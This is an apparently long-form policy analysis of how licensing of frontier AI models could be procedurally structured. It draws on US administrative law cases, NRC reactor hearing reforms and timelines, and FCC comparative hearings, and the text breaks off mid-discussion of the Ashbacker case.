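# Hearings, records and speed in the licensing of frontier AI models

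## Hearings, written records and court review in licensing

A licence is a government permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Under licensing, also called approval regulation, a reactor operator or drug maker must wait for an authority's decision before starting, whereas under most other laws a firm acts first and answers for any harm later. Researchers and legislators have proposed licensing for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. Any such regime needs rules on who may be heard, what counts as evidence, how long the agency may take and what a court may do afterwards. These rules affect the speed of licensing and the chances that the regulator will approve a model it should have stopped (false approval) or stop one it should have approved (false refusal).

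In the United States, the general law of agency procedure is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). Section 551, in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, defines a licence very broadly, to include any "permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission". Under the APA, an agency's decision on a licence is an "order", and the process of reaching it is "adjudication", even when nothing like a trial takes place. An agency is therefore adjudicating when it decides that one company may release one model, but making a rule when it announces that every model above a certain size must pass a test.

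### One application, from filing to judgment

The First Circuit's opinion in *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1978) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handled a single application. In August 1974 the Public Service Company of New Hampshire asked for permission to discharge heated water from a nuclear power station it planned to build at Seabrook. The water would go back into the Gulf of Maine 39°F warmer than it came out. This did not meet the EPA's standards, so the company also asked for an exemption. To get one, it had to show that a weaker limit would still protect the local fish, shellfish and wildlife.

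The EPA's regional head held an informal public hearing in January 1975 and approved the cooling system in June. Two opponents, an anti-pollution league and the state Audubon Society, asked for a trial-like hearing, and he agreed. An administrative law judge, the official who presides over such hearings, took evidence in March and April 1976 and sent the record to the regional head, who reversed his decision and denied the application in November.

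The company appealed to the EPA's Administrator in Washington. He convened six in-house advisers, who reported after a few days that the company had proved its case on every point except the effect of "backflushing", in which the plant would run very hot water back through the intake tunnel to kill whatever was living there. The Administrator asked the company for more information on backflushing, let the opponents comment in writing but refused them a further hearing, and granted the exemption.

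The opponents sued, and in February 1978 the court sent the decision back because of how the agency had reached it. The Administrator reaffirmed his approval, and the opponents sued again (First Circuit, 1979). They lost on 2 May 1979, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1979). The process had taken four years and nine months, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was running a separate review of the same plant.

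The six advisers made the most serious error. They agreed with the regional head that the record held too little data on how much heat the local species could stand, but then relied on "the scientific literature", which nobody had put in evidence and no party had a chance to answer. The First Circuit objected, without questioning the science, that agency staff had filled a gap in the applicant's proof, which they were "free to do" as witnesses "but not as deciders". An AI regulator could easily do the same. If its own engineers tested a model during the review and passed the results privately to the person deciding, an opponent or a disappointed applicant could cite this precedent, provided that the law required a formal hearing.

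### The two tracks

A formal hearing is a trial-like proceeding before an agency, with sworn witnesses, cross-examination and a decision based only on the hearing record. Section 554 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) calls for one when another statute requires a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". The agency must tell the parties the time and place of the hearing, the legal authority for it, and the facts and law at issue.

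Section 556 governs the hearing. The presiding official can administer oaths and issue subpoenas. The party asking for the order, usually the applicant in a licensing case, carries the burden of proof. Under the National Archives text of the section, parties may cross-examine witnesses only as far as "a full and true disclosure of the facts" requires, and the transcript, exhibits and filings are the exclusive record for the decision. Section 557, in the Office of the Federal Register's *Administrative Procedure Act*, covers the steps after the hearing. The parties may propose findings and object to a draft decision. The decision must include reasons on every material issue, and interested outsiders may not talk privately to the deciding officials about the merits.

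Congress made the formal track less demanding for initial licences. The agency may hold a paper hearing, taking all or part of the evidence in writing, if that does not prejudice a party. The rule that separates an agency's investigators and prosecutors from its decision-makers does not apply. An official who heard the evidence must normally recommend a decision before the agency head rules, but for an initial licence the agency can skip this step if it finds that the "due and timely execution of its functions imperatively and unavoidably so requires". This exception lets the agency act faster within the formal track, but the test is strict.

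In the Seabrook case, the court held that the written-evidence shortcut does not apply where the licensing statute itself provides for a public hearing. The judges reasoned that otherwise an agency could hold a hearing for ten minutes and collect the rest of the evidence on paper.

Two of Section 554's exceptions could matter for AI. The section's formal hearing requirements do not cover "the conduct of military or foreign affairs functions" or decisions that "rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections". A licence that depended only on passing a fixed set of tests might well qualify for the testing exception. The exception would be harder to claim if experts had to argue over what the results meant, and Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that the field still lacked a robust and comprehensive set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities.

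All other adjudication is informal, meaning that the agency decides a single case without a trial-like hearing, usually on written submissions. The APA requires little more than that the agency decide within a reasonable time, give prompt notice of a refusal with brief grounds, and be ready to defend the decision in court. Agencies often add procedures of their own. Under the EPA rules described in vLex's *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. E.P.A*, the operator of a hazardous-waste facility could file written arguments, speak at an informal hearing, and bring legal and technical advisers.

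| | Formal hearing | Informal adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A statute that requires a decision "on the record" after a hearing | Any other decision in a single case |
| Evidence | Testimony and exhibits; written evidence possible for initial licences | Usually written submissions, under the agency's own rules |
| Cross-examination | Where full disclosure of the facts requires it | None, unless another rule provides it |
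| Basis of decision | The hearing record alone | The material before the agency when it decided |
| Private contact with outsiders | Barred on the merits | No general bar in the APA |
| Court's test for findings of fact | Substantial evidence | Arbitrary-and-capricious standard |

### How courts choose between them

Many licensing statutes provide for a hearing without saying it must be "on the record". The Clean Water Act provisions in the Seabrook case required only an "opportunity for public hearing". The court presumed that, unless the statute indicates otherwise, "an adjudicatory hearing subject to judicial review must be on the record". The judges reasoned that the EPA was settling disputed facts about one applicant, and that without a closed record its decision about the estuary might rest on evidence no court would see. An "opportunity" for a hearing does not, however, require the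 EPA to hold one on every permit. In 1980 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the EPA's extension of a California sewage plant's permit without a hearing, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *High Court Validates EPA's Procedures for NPDES Hearings* (1980) describes.

In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. EPA* (1989), a dispute over clean-up orders at hazardous-waste sites, the D.C. Circuit dropped any presumption in favour of formal hearings. It upheld the EPA's informal procedure because such orders would raise fewer factual disputes and because the presiding officer could fit the hearing to the case. The court did not let the agency rely on its need for swift adjudication, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. EPA*. An AI agency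 defending a short procedure would be wise to offer a reason other than speed.

The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, gave up its own presumption in favour of formal hearings in *Dominion Energy Brayton Point, LLC v. Johnson* (2006). By then the EPA had abolished formal hearings for discharge permits after applying the usual due-process balancing test, which weighs private interests, the risk of error and the government's interest. The court said that it did not disparage the reasoning in the Seabrook case, but it found the statute unclear and accepted the agency's later, reasonable reading under *Chevron*. In *Chevron and Hearing Rights*, Jordan (2009) objected that the appeals courts had extended *Chevron* to this question without thorough analysis. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Administrative Procedure & Practice* points out that the Ninth Circuit, on the west coast, never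 formally withdrew its own 1977 decision in favour of formal hearings.

The Supreme Court overturned *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. *Summer 2026 Update* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2026) describes this as a fundamental change in how law teachers must treat court review of agencies' readings of statutes. *Loper Bright* left earlier holdings in place for the statutes they concerned, so the EPA can presumably keep its informal permit hearings. A new AI statute would have no such protection. If Congress promised a "public hearing" on each model and said no more, a court might or might not revive the Seabrook presumption, and the agency's preference would not settle the question. Congress could prevent a lawsuit over this with one sentence that either requires a decision on the record or rules out sections 556 and 557.

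Staff review and internal appeals can take years even without a formal hearing. The power station in the *Dominion* case applied to renew its permit in 1998. The EPA issued a proposed final permit in October 2003, and when its internal appeals board ruled in February 2006, it still ordered a limited remand. By then the process had taken at least seven years. One case cannot show how much time formal hearings add on average.

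### Renewal and withdrawal

An existing licensee can often keep operating while it waits for a decision. Under section 558(c), in the National Archives text, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency considers a timely application to renew it. This is a default rule, meaning a rule about what the applicant may do while the agency is deciding and what happens if a deadline passes without a decision. A newcomer faces the opposite default and may not start the activity until it has a licence. It is unclear which default would apply to an updated AI model. A developer would say that it was continuing a licensed service, and an agency might answer that the new version was a new product.

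Under the same section, before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must give the licensee written notice of the facts that may justify doing so and an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance". An AI company, for example, might get a few weeks to repair a faulty safeguard. These requirements do not apply if the licensee acted wilfully, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise".

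The safety exception could cover most revocations of frontier model licences, since an agency would rarely want to revoke one for any reason except danger. The exception lets the agency skip the warning but does not specify what hearing must follow. In the Seabrook case, the court read section 558(c) as not itself adding a right to a formal hearing, so the licensing statute would have to set how long a provisional order (a temporary restriction that takes effect before the full finding or hearing) could last.

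### What a court reviews

A party that loses before the agency can usually go to court, but it does not get a new trial. *Judicial Review of Agency Action*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States, notes that the APA restates the general principles of review and leaves the mechanics to other statutes and court rules. Those principles are in section 706 (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Scope of review*, 2011), which requires a court to set aside a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". After a formal hearing, the court must also decide whether substantial evidence supports the agency's findings. Antonin Scalia, then an appeals judge, wrote in 1984 that the two tests require the same amount of evidence, but that after a formal hearing the evidence must be in the closed record.

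In record-based review, a court judges an agency's decision on the agency's stated reasons and on the administrative record, which is the documents and evidence the agency had when it decided. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Overton Park*, which concerned a motorway through a park in Memphis. The Secretary of Transportation had approved the route without explaining why he saw no feasible and prudent alternative. The Court did not require formal findings, but it refused to accept explanations that officials had written for the lawsuit, and it sent the case back for review on the full record that had been before the Secretary.

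Two years later *Camp v. Pitts* applied the idea to a licence. The federal bank regulator had rejected an application to open a new bank in South Carolina, with no hearing and only a brief letter of explanation. An appeals court ordered a new trial of the facts. The Supreme Court held that the judge should instead review the record the agency already had and, if the explanation was too thin to review, ask the agency for a better one. This is the most useful of the old cases for AI because it shows that an agency can refuse a licence without a hearing, give only a short written explanation, and still face real review in court.

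*State Farm* (1983) defined how courts apply the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. The government had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could detach. It had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court held that an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important aspect of the problem, relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to believe. If an agency refused a license because a model was skilled at finding software flaws, but never mentioned the developer's safeguards, the developer could challenge the refusal on the first of these grounds.

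*Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies on the meaning of statutes but left deference on facts and judgement in place, and *Seven County* (2025) reinforced the latter. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah, and a lower court faulted the board's environmental study for not looking hard enough at the oil wells and refineries the line would serve. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges owe agencies substantial deference on how widely and how deeply to investigate. The case arose under one environmental statute, so its reach beyond that statute is arguable. Together, the two decisions suggest that courts would defer little to an AI agency on whether a model counts as "frontier" under an unclear law, but a good deal on whether the agency ran enough tests.

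Under *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), a person accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury if the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties. An AI agency could probably still refuse or revoke licences in its own proceedings, but it might have to sue in federal court to collect fines for conduct that resembles a traditional legal wrong such as fraud.

A change outside the APA may also make court review more important. Hickman and colleagues report that in June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that let Congress protect the heads of independent commissions from dismissal by the president. Congress could still create an AI commission, but it probably could not assure applicants that the commissioners were protected in this way.

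### Four points at which a licence could apply

The procedure also depends on what the licence is for. Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to deploy a frontier model widely from a licence to develop one, and reserved both for activities with evidence of potential large-scale harm. Their arguments lead to a finer division into training a model, possessing its weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model), using it internally and releasing it.

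When an agency considers a training licence, it can examine the developer's plans, security and risk assessment, but it has no model to test yet. A possession licence treats the model's weights as a dangerous object, which could be stolen before any release. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, under which holders must register, undergo security checks and submit to inspections. A licence for internal use would cover the period when a company's staff use a model it has not released. Anderljung and colleagues noted that such use blurs the line between development and deployment, and that some companies may never release a model. A release licence gives the agency the most evidence, since the model is finished or nearly so, but it also comes latest. Where release means publishing the weights or code, requiring a licence may also raise the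 constitutional problem of prior restraint, a government bar on speech before publication.

The test for who must apply for a licence has to suit the stage of development being licensed. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares laws that use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, with laws that use capability. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so a training licence can use it. Capability is more closely related to risk, but it is hard to know before the model is trained. Compute thresholds also become outdated as better methods produce strong models with less compute. An agency can update a threshold faster than Congress can, though the paper lists the end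 of *Chevron* deference as one obstacle to quick updates.

The effect of withdrawing a licence also depends on the stage. An agency can order a company to stop a training run or shut down a hosted service, but revoking a release licence does not recover published weights that others have already copied, so a mistaken approval at that stage is close to permanent.

### Seven weeks, and the record that goes stale

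Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, found in 2026 that the lead in capability changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would have changed roughly 35 times while the Seabrook application was pending. A developer that waits much longer than seven weeks for permission may find that a rival has overtaken the model under review. Losing the lead hurts the developer, but the model may be as dangerous as it was the week before.

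Delay also makes the evidence less relevant. Seabrook's design used the same once-through cooling in 1979 as in 1974, so a study of local fish in the second year was still somewhat relevant in the fifth. AI developers, however, keep changing a model while others review it. They may retrain it to refuse more requests or connect it to new tools, and either step can change what it can or will do. The test results in the record then describe an earlier version. Anderljung and colleagues advised developers to repeat a risk assessment when significant new information about a model's capabilities appears after release, and the same reasoning applies during a review.

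The agency could require the applicant to freeze the model. That would keep the record accurate but prevent the developer from fixing faults found during the review. The agency could instead reopen the record for each new version, but the other parties would want to answer the new evidence, as the opponents did over backflushing, and a developer that updates every few weeks might never get a decision. A third option is a licence that also covers later versions, as long as specified test results stay within stated limits. This would rely more heavily on the tests, and the agency would need the power to check the results after issuing the licence.

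None of these choices helps much once the case is in court. The judge reviews the record as it stood on the day of the decision, and the model may be out of use by the time of that review. Federal courts normally dismiss disputes that no longer matter to the parties. They make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur and too short-lived to review in time, and a developer with a series of similar models might qualify. Even if the case is heard, a successful challenger usually wins only an order that the agency decide again, as the opponents did at Seabrook in 1978.

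## Nuclear reactor licences and the statutory hearing

Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives people a right to be heard before the government licenses a nuclear reactor near them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), led by five commissioners, issues the licences. If "any person whose interest may be affected" asks for a hearing and raises a proper objection, the NRC must hold a contested hearing. It must also hold a hearing, known as the mandatory hearing, before it lets a company build a reactor, even if nobody objects.

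Congress added the mandatory hearing in 1957. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and according to the NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), Congress worried that the public could see little of the commission's licensing. In 1956 the commission had approved construction of a fast reactor near Detroit despite its safety advisers' doubts, and had withheld their report. When Congress split the agency in 1974 and gave regulation to the NRC, it kept the hearing requirement.

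The Act requires thirty days' notice of the mandatory hearing and one announcement in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. It does not set a procedure, a date or a list of findings. The NRC has used this freedom to change the hearing from a review of its staff's work to an exchange of written statements and, since June 2026, to a public meeting. An AI statute that provided for a "hearing" without defining it might give its agency the same freedom, though since *Loper Bright* the courts would ultimately decide what the term meant.

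### From an objection to a court

A contested hearing starts with a petition to intervene. The NRC announces the opportunity to petition once it accepts an application for review. A petitioner must first show standing, meaning a personal stake that the licence could harm. The NRC borrows its tests for standing from the federal courts, and it generally presumes that anyone living within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor has standing.

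This presumption would not work for AI models, because a model on the internet is equally close to everyone. Congress would have to say whether a rival developer, a worried user or a research group counts as affected. If everyone counted, the agency would need another way to limit the number of parties.

The petitioner also needs at least one admissible contention, a specific claim that the application is wrong or incomplete. The contention must matter to the licensing decision, have some support from facts or expert opinion, and identify the part of the application in dispute. For example, a petitioner may succeed by arguing, with a hydrologist's support, that the application underestimates flooding at the site, but a general argument that reactors are dangerous will fail. Under rules that the NRC completed in autumn 2026, petitioners must also name the legal requirement at stake and say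 whether the application omits something or gets it wrong, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. The NRC did not change the standing test.

An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board usually decides whether to admit the petitioner and then hears the admitted contentions. It does not review the rest of the application. Its members, normally a lawyer and two technical experts, are independent of the staff reviewing the application. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court of appeals.

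In *NRC v. Texas*, decided on 18 June 2025, the Supreme Court limited who can challenge an NRC licence in court. The NRC had licensed a private company to store nuclear waste temporarily at a site away from any reactor. Some challengers had tried and failed to join the NRC proceeding, and others had only sent comments and letters. The Fifth Circuit let them sue anyway, on the theory that anybody may challenge an agency that exceeds its powers.

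The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue*, the majority relied on the wording of the Hobbs Act, which governs court review of NRC licences. The Act allows a suit by a "party aggrieved", whereas the APA refers to a "person" aggrieved, and the majority concluded that a party must be someone the agency has admitted to the proceeding. It therefore did not rule on whether the NRC had the power to license the site. The three dissenters argued that the NRC lacked that power.

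After this decision, the NRC's tests for standing and contentions also determine who can challenge a licence in court. A rejected petitioner can still ask a court to review the rejection, as one did unsuccessfully in this case, but cannot challenge the licence itself. The drafters of an AI licensing law could produce the same result, perhaps unintentionally, by copying the Hobbs Act's wording.

### Moving the hearing ahead of construction

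Until 1989 a company needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, and opponents could ask for a hearing on each. The second hearing came when the plant was nearly finished and the owners had spent most of the money. At Seabrook, the plant in the dispute over heated water, the owners finished the first reactor in 1986 but did not get a full-power licence until March 1990. The main obstacle was a dispute over evacuation plans, which neighbouring Massachusetts refused to help prepare.

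In 1989 the NRC created the combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. The main hearing takes place before construction. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the finished plant must pass, with the result required for each. Before the reactor starts up, opponents can get another hearing only if they make an initial showing that the plant has missed or will miss one of those results, and that the failure would endanger the public. The full D.C. Circuit upheld this arrangement in 1992, and Congress wrote it into section 189a later that year.

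An AI agency could hold its hearing before training, to settle which tests the model must pass, and later hear disputes only over whether it had passed. This would spare the developer a long wait with a finished model, but it would work only if the agency could write the right tests in advance. While engineers can specify what pressure a reactor vessel must withstand before anyone builds it, nobody can yet list all the dangerous abilities a new model might have. The agency would therefore also need the power to revisit the choice of tests after training.

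Companies may still choose the older two-licence route. TerraPower, which is developing a sodium-cooled reactor called Natrium, did so for its plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming.

### Less formal hearings after 2004

The Atomic Energy Commission once believed that the Act required a formal hearing in every contested case. The NRC now holds, in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), that informal hearings are enough for everything except uranium enrichment plants. In 2004 the NRC rewrote its rules to handle the many applications it expected for new plants, licence renewals and waste stores.

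Under the 2004 rules, the parties in most cases submit their testimony in writing and the board asks the questions. A party may cross-examine a witness only if the board decides that cross-examination is needed for an adequate record. The parties must hand over relevant documents without being asked, a requirement that replaced most of the older process of demanding papers and questioning witnesses before the hearing. The NRC kept the trial-like procedure mainly for disputes about an eyewitness's credibility or a person's motives. An AI case might raise such a dispute if a former employee claimed that a developer had hidden bad test results.

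Citizens Awareness Network, an anti-nuclear group, and others challenged the rules. In *Citizens Awareness Network v. United States* (2004), the First Circuit upheld them without deciding whether section 189a requires a hearing "on the record". The court found that the new procedure met the APA's standards for a formal hearing either way. The APA does not give parties a right to question witnesses or demand documents before the hearing, and the NRC had assured the court that its boards would allow cross-examination wherever the APA guarantees it.

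The judges also accepted that wanting faster hearings was a rational reason to change the rules. They warned that they would hear a new challenge if the NRC did not apply the rules as it had promised. The decision suggests that even if Congress required AI licensing decisions "on the record", the licensing agency could work mostly on paper and limit cross-examination to the few points where it would help.

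### The deadlines set since 2024

The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, set deadlines for some combined licences, mainly for reactors of an approved design at an existing nuclear site. The NRC must finish its safety and environmental reviews within 18 months of accepting the application, finish any hearings within two years, and decide within 25 months.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 went further. It requires a final decision within 18 months on an application to build and operate any new reactor, and within one year on an application to keep an existing one running. The order enforces these deadlines by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can charge the applicant. An applicant does not get a licence by default if the NRC misses a deadline. The order also instructs the NRC to consider, alongside safety, the benefits of nuclear power for the economy and national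 security.

The NRC acknowledged that the timetable in its hearing rules would overrun the order's deadlines "by a significant margin" in most cases, and that actual hearings sometimes took much longer than the timetable. It began revising its rules with *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (Federal Register, 2025), which took effect on 26 November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that the NRC issued the rule without public comment, although part of it seemed to affect the public interest.

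In April 2026 the NRC reconsidered a requirement, dating from the 1970s, that the official in charge of the mandatory hearing make specific findings about the environment. The NRC's predecessor had added it after *Calvert Cliffs* (1971), in which the D.C. Circuit held that the agency could not leave environmental issues out of hearings that dealt with safety. In *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), the NRC read the case as requiring only that environmental and safety issues be treated equally. It reasoned that because its rules no longer required safety findings in the hearing, it could drop the environmental ones too.

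The hearing no longer has to produce findings, so it does not have to wait for the evidence. Under the June 2026 policy, the NRC will hold it about 30 days after accepting an application, near the site if possible. A staff facilitator will run it like a local council's public hearing, and no commissioner has to attend. Previously, the commissioners used the hearing to check whether the staff's finished review was adequate, and the public could read the documents but not speak.

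The NRC argued that the old check was no longer necessary because the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest ended in 1974, the industry now has 94 operating reactors, and the staff has decades of experience. It also argued that people can influence a review more easily at the start than at the end. That is persuasive, but an early meeting cannot replace the later check, because the staff has not yet written anything to check. Speaking at the meeting presumably would not make anyone a "party" who could go to court, since the NRC has said that its adjudication rules do not apply to the meeting.

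The other arguments are weaker for new kinds of reactor, which have less operating experience. Some of the concern that moved Congress in 1957 has also returned, because Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power when it licenses reactors.

The NRC proposed a new rule for contested hearings in March 2026 and published the final version on 3 November. It applies to proceedings announced from 3 December. Hearings under the old system "often took years", according to the agency's announcement, reproduced in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The new rule sorts cases into three tracks by complexity. The NRC expects to complete standard and focused cases in about 11 to 13.5 months, and expedited cases, such as certain small increases in a reactor's power, in under six months.

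Most of the time saved should come from starting hearings earlier. Evidentiary hearings used to wait until the staff had finished its review. Now a hearing starts as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention, while the staff is still working. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) quotes the NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, as saying that the contested hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent", meaning the step that determines how long the whole process takes.

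Opponents are at a disadvantage because they must argue their case before they have seen the staff's safety evaluation. They can raise a new contention if new information appears, but after a fixed date they must meet the much stricter test for reopening a closed record. An AI agency that ran its hearing alongside its tests would face a worse version of this problem, since the most important evidence might arrive in the last week.

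The NRC dropped two of its proposals after public comment. One would have required groups' representatives to be lawyers. The agency had complained that non-lawyers often misunderstood the rules and made arguments that a board could not consider. The other would have made the parties argue the merits of a contention before the board decided whether to admit it. Both would have made it harder for small local groups to take part.

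### How much of the time goes on hearings

To measure how much time a hearing adds, one has to separate the hearing from the staff's review. The NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) gives most of the dates for Kemmerer. TerraPower applied on 28 March 2024, and the NRC accepted the application for review on 21 May. On 4 June it invited petitions to intervene, and nobody filed one.

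The staff first planned to finish its review in August 2026. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC gives TerraPower good news on Kemmerer construction permit* (2025) reported that the staff completed a draft safety evaluation in February 2025, a month early, and moved its target to June 2026. The staff completed the environmental study in October 2025 and the final safety evaluation in November. The mandatory hearing followed, still in its old form as a check on the staff's work. The commissioners voted to grant the permit on 4 March 2026, according to TerraPower's *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit* (2026).

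The staff therefore took about 20 months from the filing date, and the hearing and vote added a little over three. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant* gives 18 months for the review, counting only the staff's work after it accepted the application. The Kemmerer vote came more than 21 months after acceptance. The staff noted in its statement that Executive Order 14300 did not cover this application. If it had, the staff's review alone would have taken the full 18 months allowed, and even an uncontested hearing afterwards would have pushed the decision past the deadline.

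The NRC staff finished its review of TerraPower's application nine months ahead of its first schedule, without any change to the hearing. It attributed this to a small core team, audits of the company's documents instead of long exchanges of letters, and shorter reports. It also sent only the riskiest parts of its review to the agency's lawyers for full advice. TerraPower had discussed the design with the NRC for years before applying, so some of the work was done before the review officially began.

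The company also received only a construction permit, which does not approve the safety of the design unless the applicant asks for that. TerraPower's subsidiary did not ask. The NRC's outside safety advisers supported the permit but listed questions for the operating licence review, including sodium fires and proof that the passive cooling works. Opponents will be able to request a hearing at that stage.

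The time spent on the first combined licence for new reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, was divided similarly. Southern Nuclear applied in March 2008, the staff finished its safety evaluation in August 2011, and the commissioners held a two-day mandatory hearing in September. They approved the licence in February 2012. The staff's review took about 40 months and the remaining steps took six. The hearing accounts for only part of those six months, because the commissioners also had to approve changes to the reactor design, which they did in December.

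A fully contested case can take more than eight years. In June 1997 a group of power companies called Private Fuel Storage applied to store used reactor fuel on the Goshute reservation in Skull Valley, Utah. The staff had finished most of its review by December 2001, when it completed the environmental study. The state of Utah fought the project before a licensing board, and the commissioners did not authorise the licence until September 2005.

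| Application | Filed | Main staff review finished | Commission decision | Time after staff review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer, Wyoming (uncontested) | March 2024 | November 2025 | March 2026 | About 3 months |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia (mandatory hearing only) | March 2008 | August 2011 | February 2012 | 6 months |
| Private Fuel Storage, Utah (contested) | June 1997 | December 2001 | September 2005 | About 45 months |

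The mandatory hearing and the decision took up roughly an eighth of the total time at Kemmerer and Vogtle. The contested hearing took up close to half at Private Fuel Storage, even though part of it ran alongside the staff's review. Private Fuel Storage was an unusually bitter case about a waste store, so it is closer to a worst case than an average one. Still, the three timelines suggest that moving the mandatory hearing to the start will save months, while limits on contested hearings could save years in the few cases where opponents obtain one.

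### Defects found and the case for hearings

The Utah hearing also produced the best evidence that hearings can improve safety. Fighter jets from a nearby air force base flew over Skull Valley. The company calculated that a crash into the site was too unlikely to matter, and the NRC staff agreed. In March 2003 the licensing board disagreed and ruled that the NRC could not license the site unless the company showed that a crash would not release radiation. After more hearings, two of the board's three members concluded in 2005 that the chance of a crash breaking open a storage cask was low enough. Utah lost, but the company first had to prove something that the staff had been willing to assume.

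In January 1984 another board refused an operating licence for the Byron plant in Illinois because it had no confidence in the quality checks on the contractors' work. The staff already knew about the problems but was prepared to deal with them itself after the hearing. An appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, the owner reinspected the work, and Byron got its licence later that year. Because of the hearing, the staff and the company could not settle the problems in private.

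The mandatory hearing had a more modest success with Vogtle, when the commissioners made their approval subject to a condition on inspecting and testing the explosive-operated valves in the emergency cooling system.

These cases do not show how often hearings find problems. The NRC granted a licence in all three, and nobody can count the mistakes that applicants and staff corrected in advance because they expected opponents to look for them. The cases also do not show that a hearing was the only way to find the problems. A second team of experts might have questioned the crash calculation just as well and more quickly.

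The industry complains that most hearings achieve much less than these did. The law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) describes the process as formalistic, lengthy and costly, and says it has at times led to long litigation over issues that made little difference to safety or the environment. A company pays for lawyers and experts for as long as a hearing lasts, and may also lose investors or a customer. The NRC estimated that its proposed changes would save the public, industry and government a combined $51.7 million over five years. That is much less than the price of a single reactor, so the argument for speed depends much more on the value of building plants sooner than on the cost of hearings.

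Supporters of hearings answer that staff reviewers need an outside check because they work with the applicant for years and can come to share its assumptions. Opponents of a licence have a strong incentive to look for weak points, and a board with its own experts can make the staff defend its conclusions. In a summary of its March proposal, the NRC itself called the contested hearing "integral" to its decisions. TMIA, a campaign group, objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* that the new mandatory hearing ends with no findings and no binding result, and that a board can dismiss a request for a contested hearing on procedural grounds.

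A contested hearing also happens only if someone petitions for one. No one did for Kemmerer, the first non-water-cooled commercial reactor that the NRC had approved in more than 40 years. The application's only hearing was therefore the commissioners' check on the staff, and after *NRC v. Texas* probably no opponent could sue. Under the June 2026 policy, a similar application would get a public meeting in its first weeks but no hearing on the finished review.

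The remaining checks are changing too. Under a rule published in November 2026, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts that reviewed Kemmerer, will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless it draws significant objections. This focus should keep the committee involved with first-of-a-kind designs, where its advice is most useful.

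FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported job cuts and unusually high departures at the NRC. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". The case for dropping the final check rested partly on the staff's expertise, so it weakens as those people leave. A new AI agency would have the same difficulty from the start because it would compete with developers for experts.

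## Cellular telephone licences and comparative hearings

The NRC decides whether one reactor is acceptable, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio frequencies, often had to choose among several acceptable applicants for a single licence. For decades it did this through comparative hearings, where the applicants argued over whose plan would serve the public best. It used these hearings for the first cellular telephone networks in the 1980s, then switched to lotteries and later to auctions.

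### Why the FCC had to hear rivals together

The rule came from *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945), a Supreme Court case about a disputed radio frequency in western Michigan. In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company applied to build a station in Grand Rapids. In May Ashbacker Radio asked to move its existing station in Muskegon to the same frequency. The FCC found that the two stations would cause each other "intolerable interference". In June it granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and set Ashbacker's for a later hearing.

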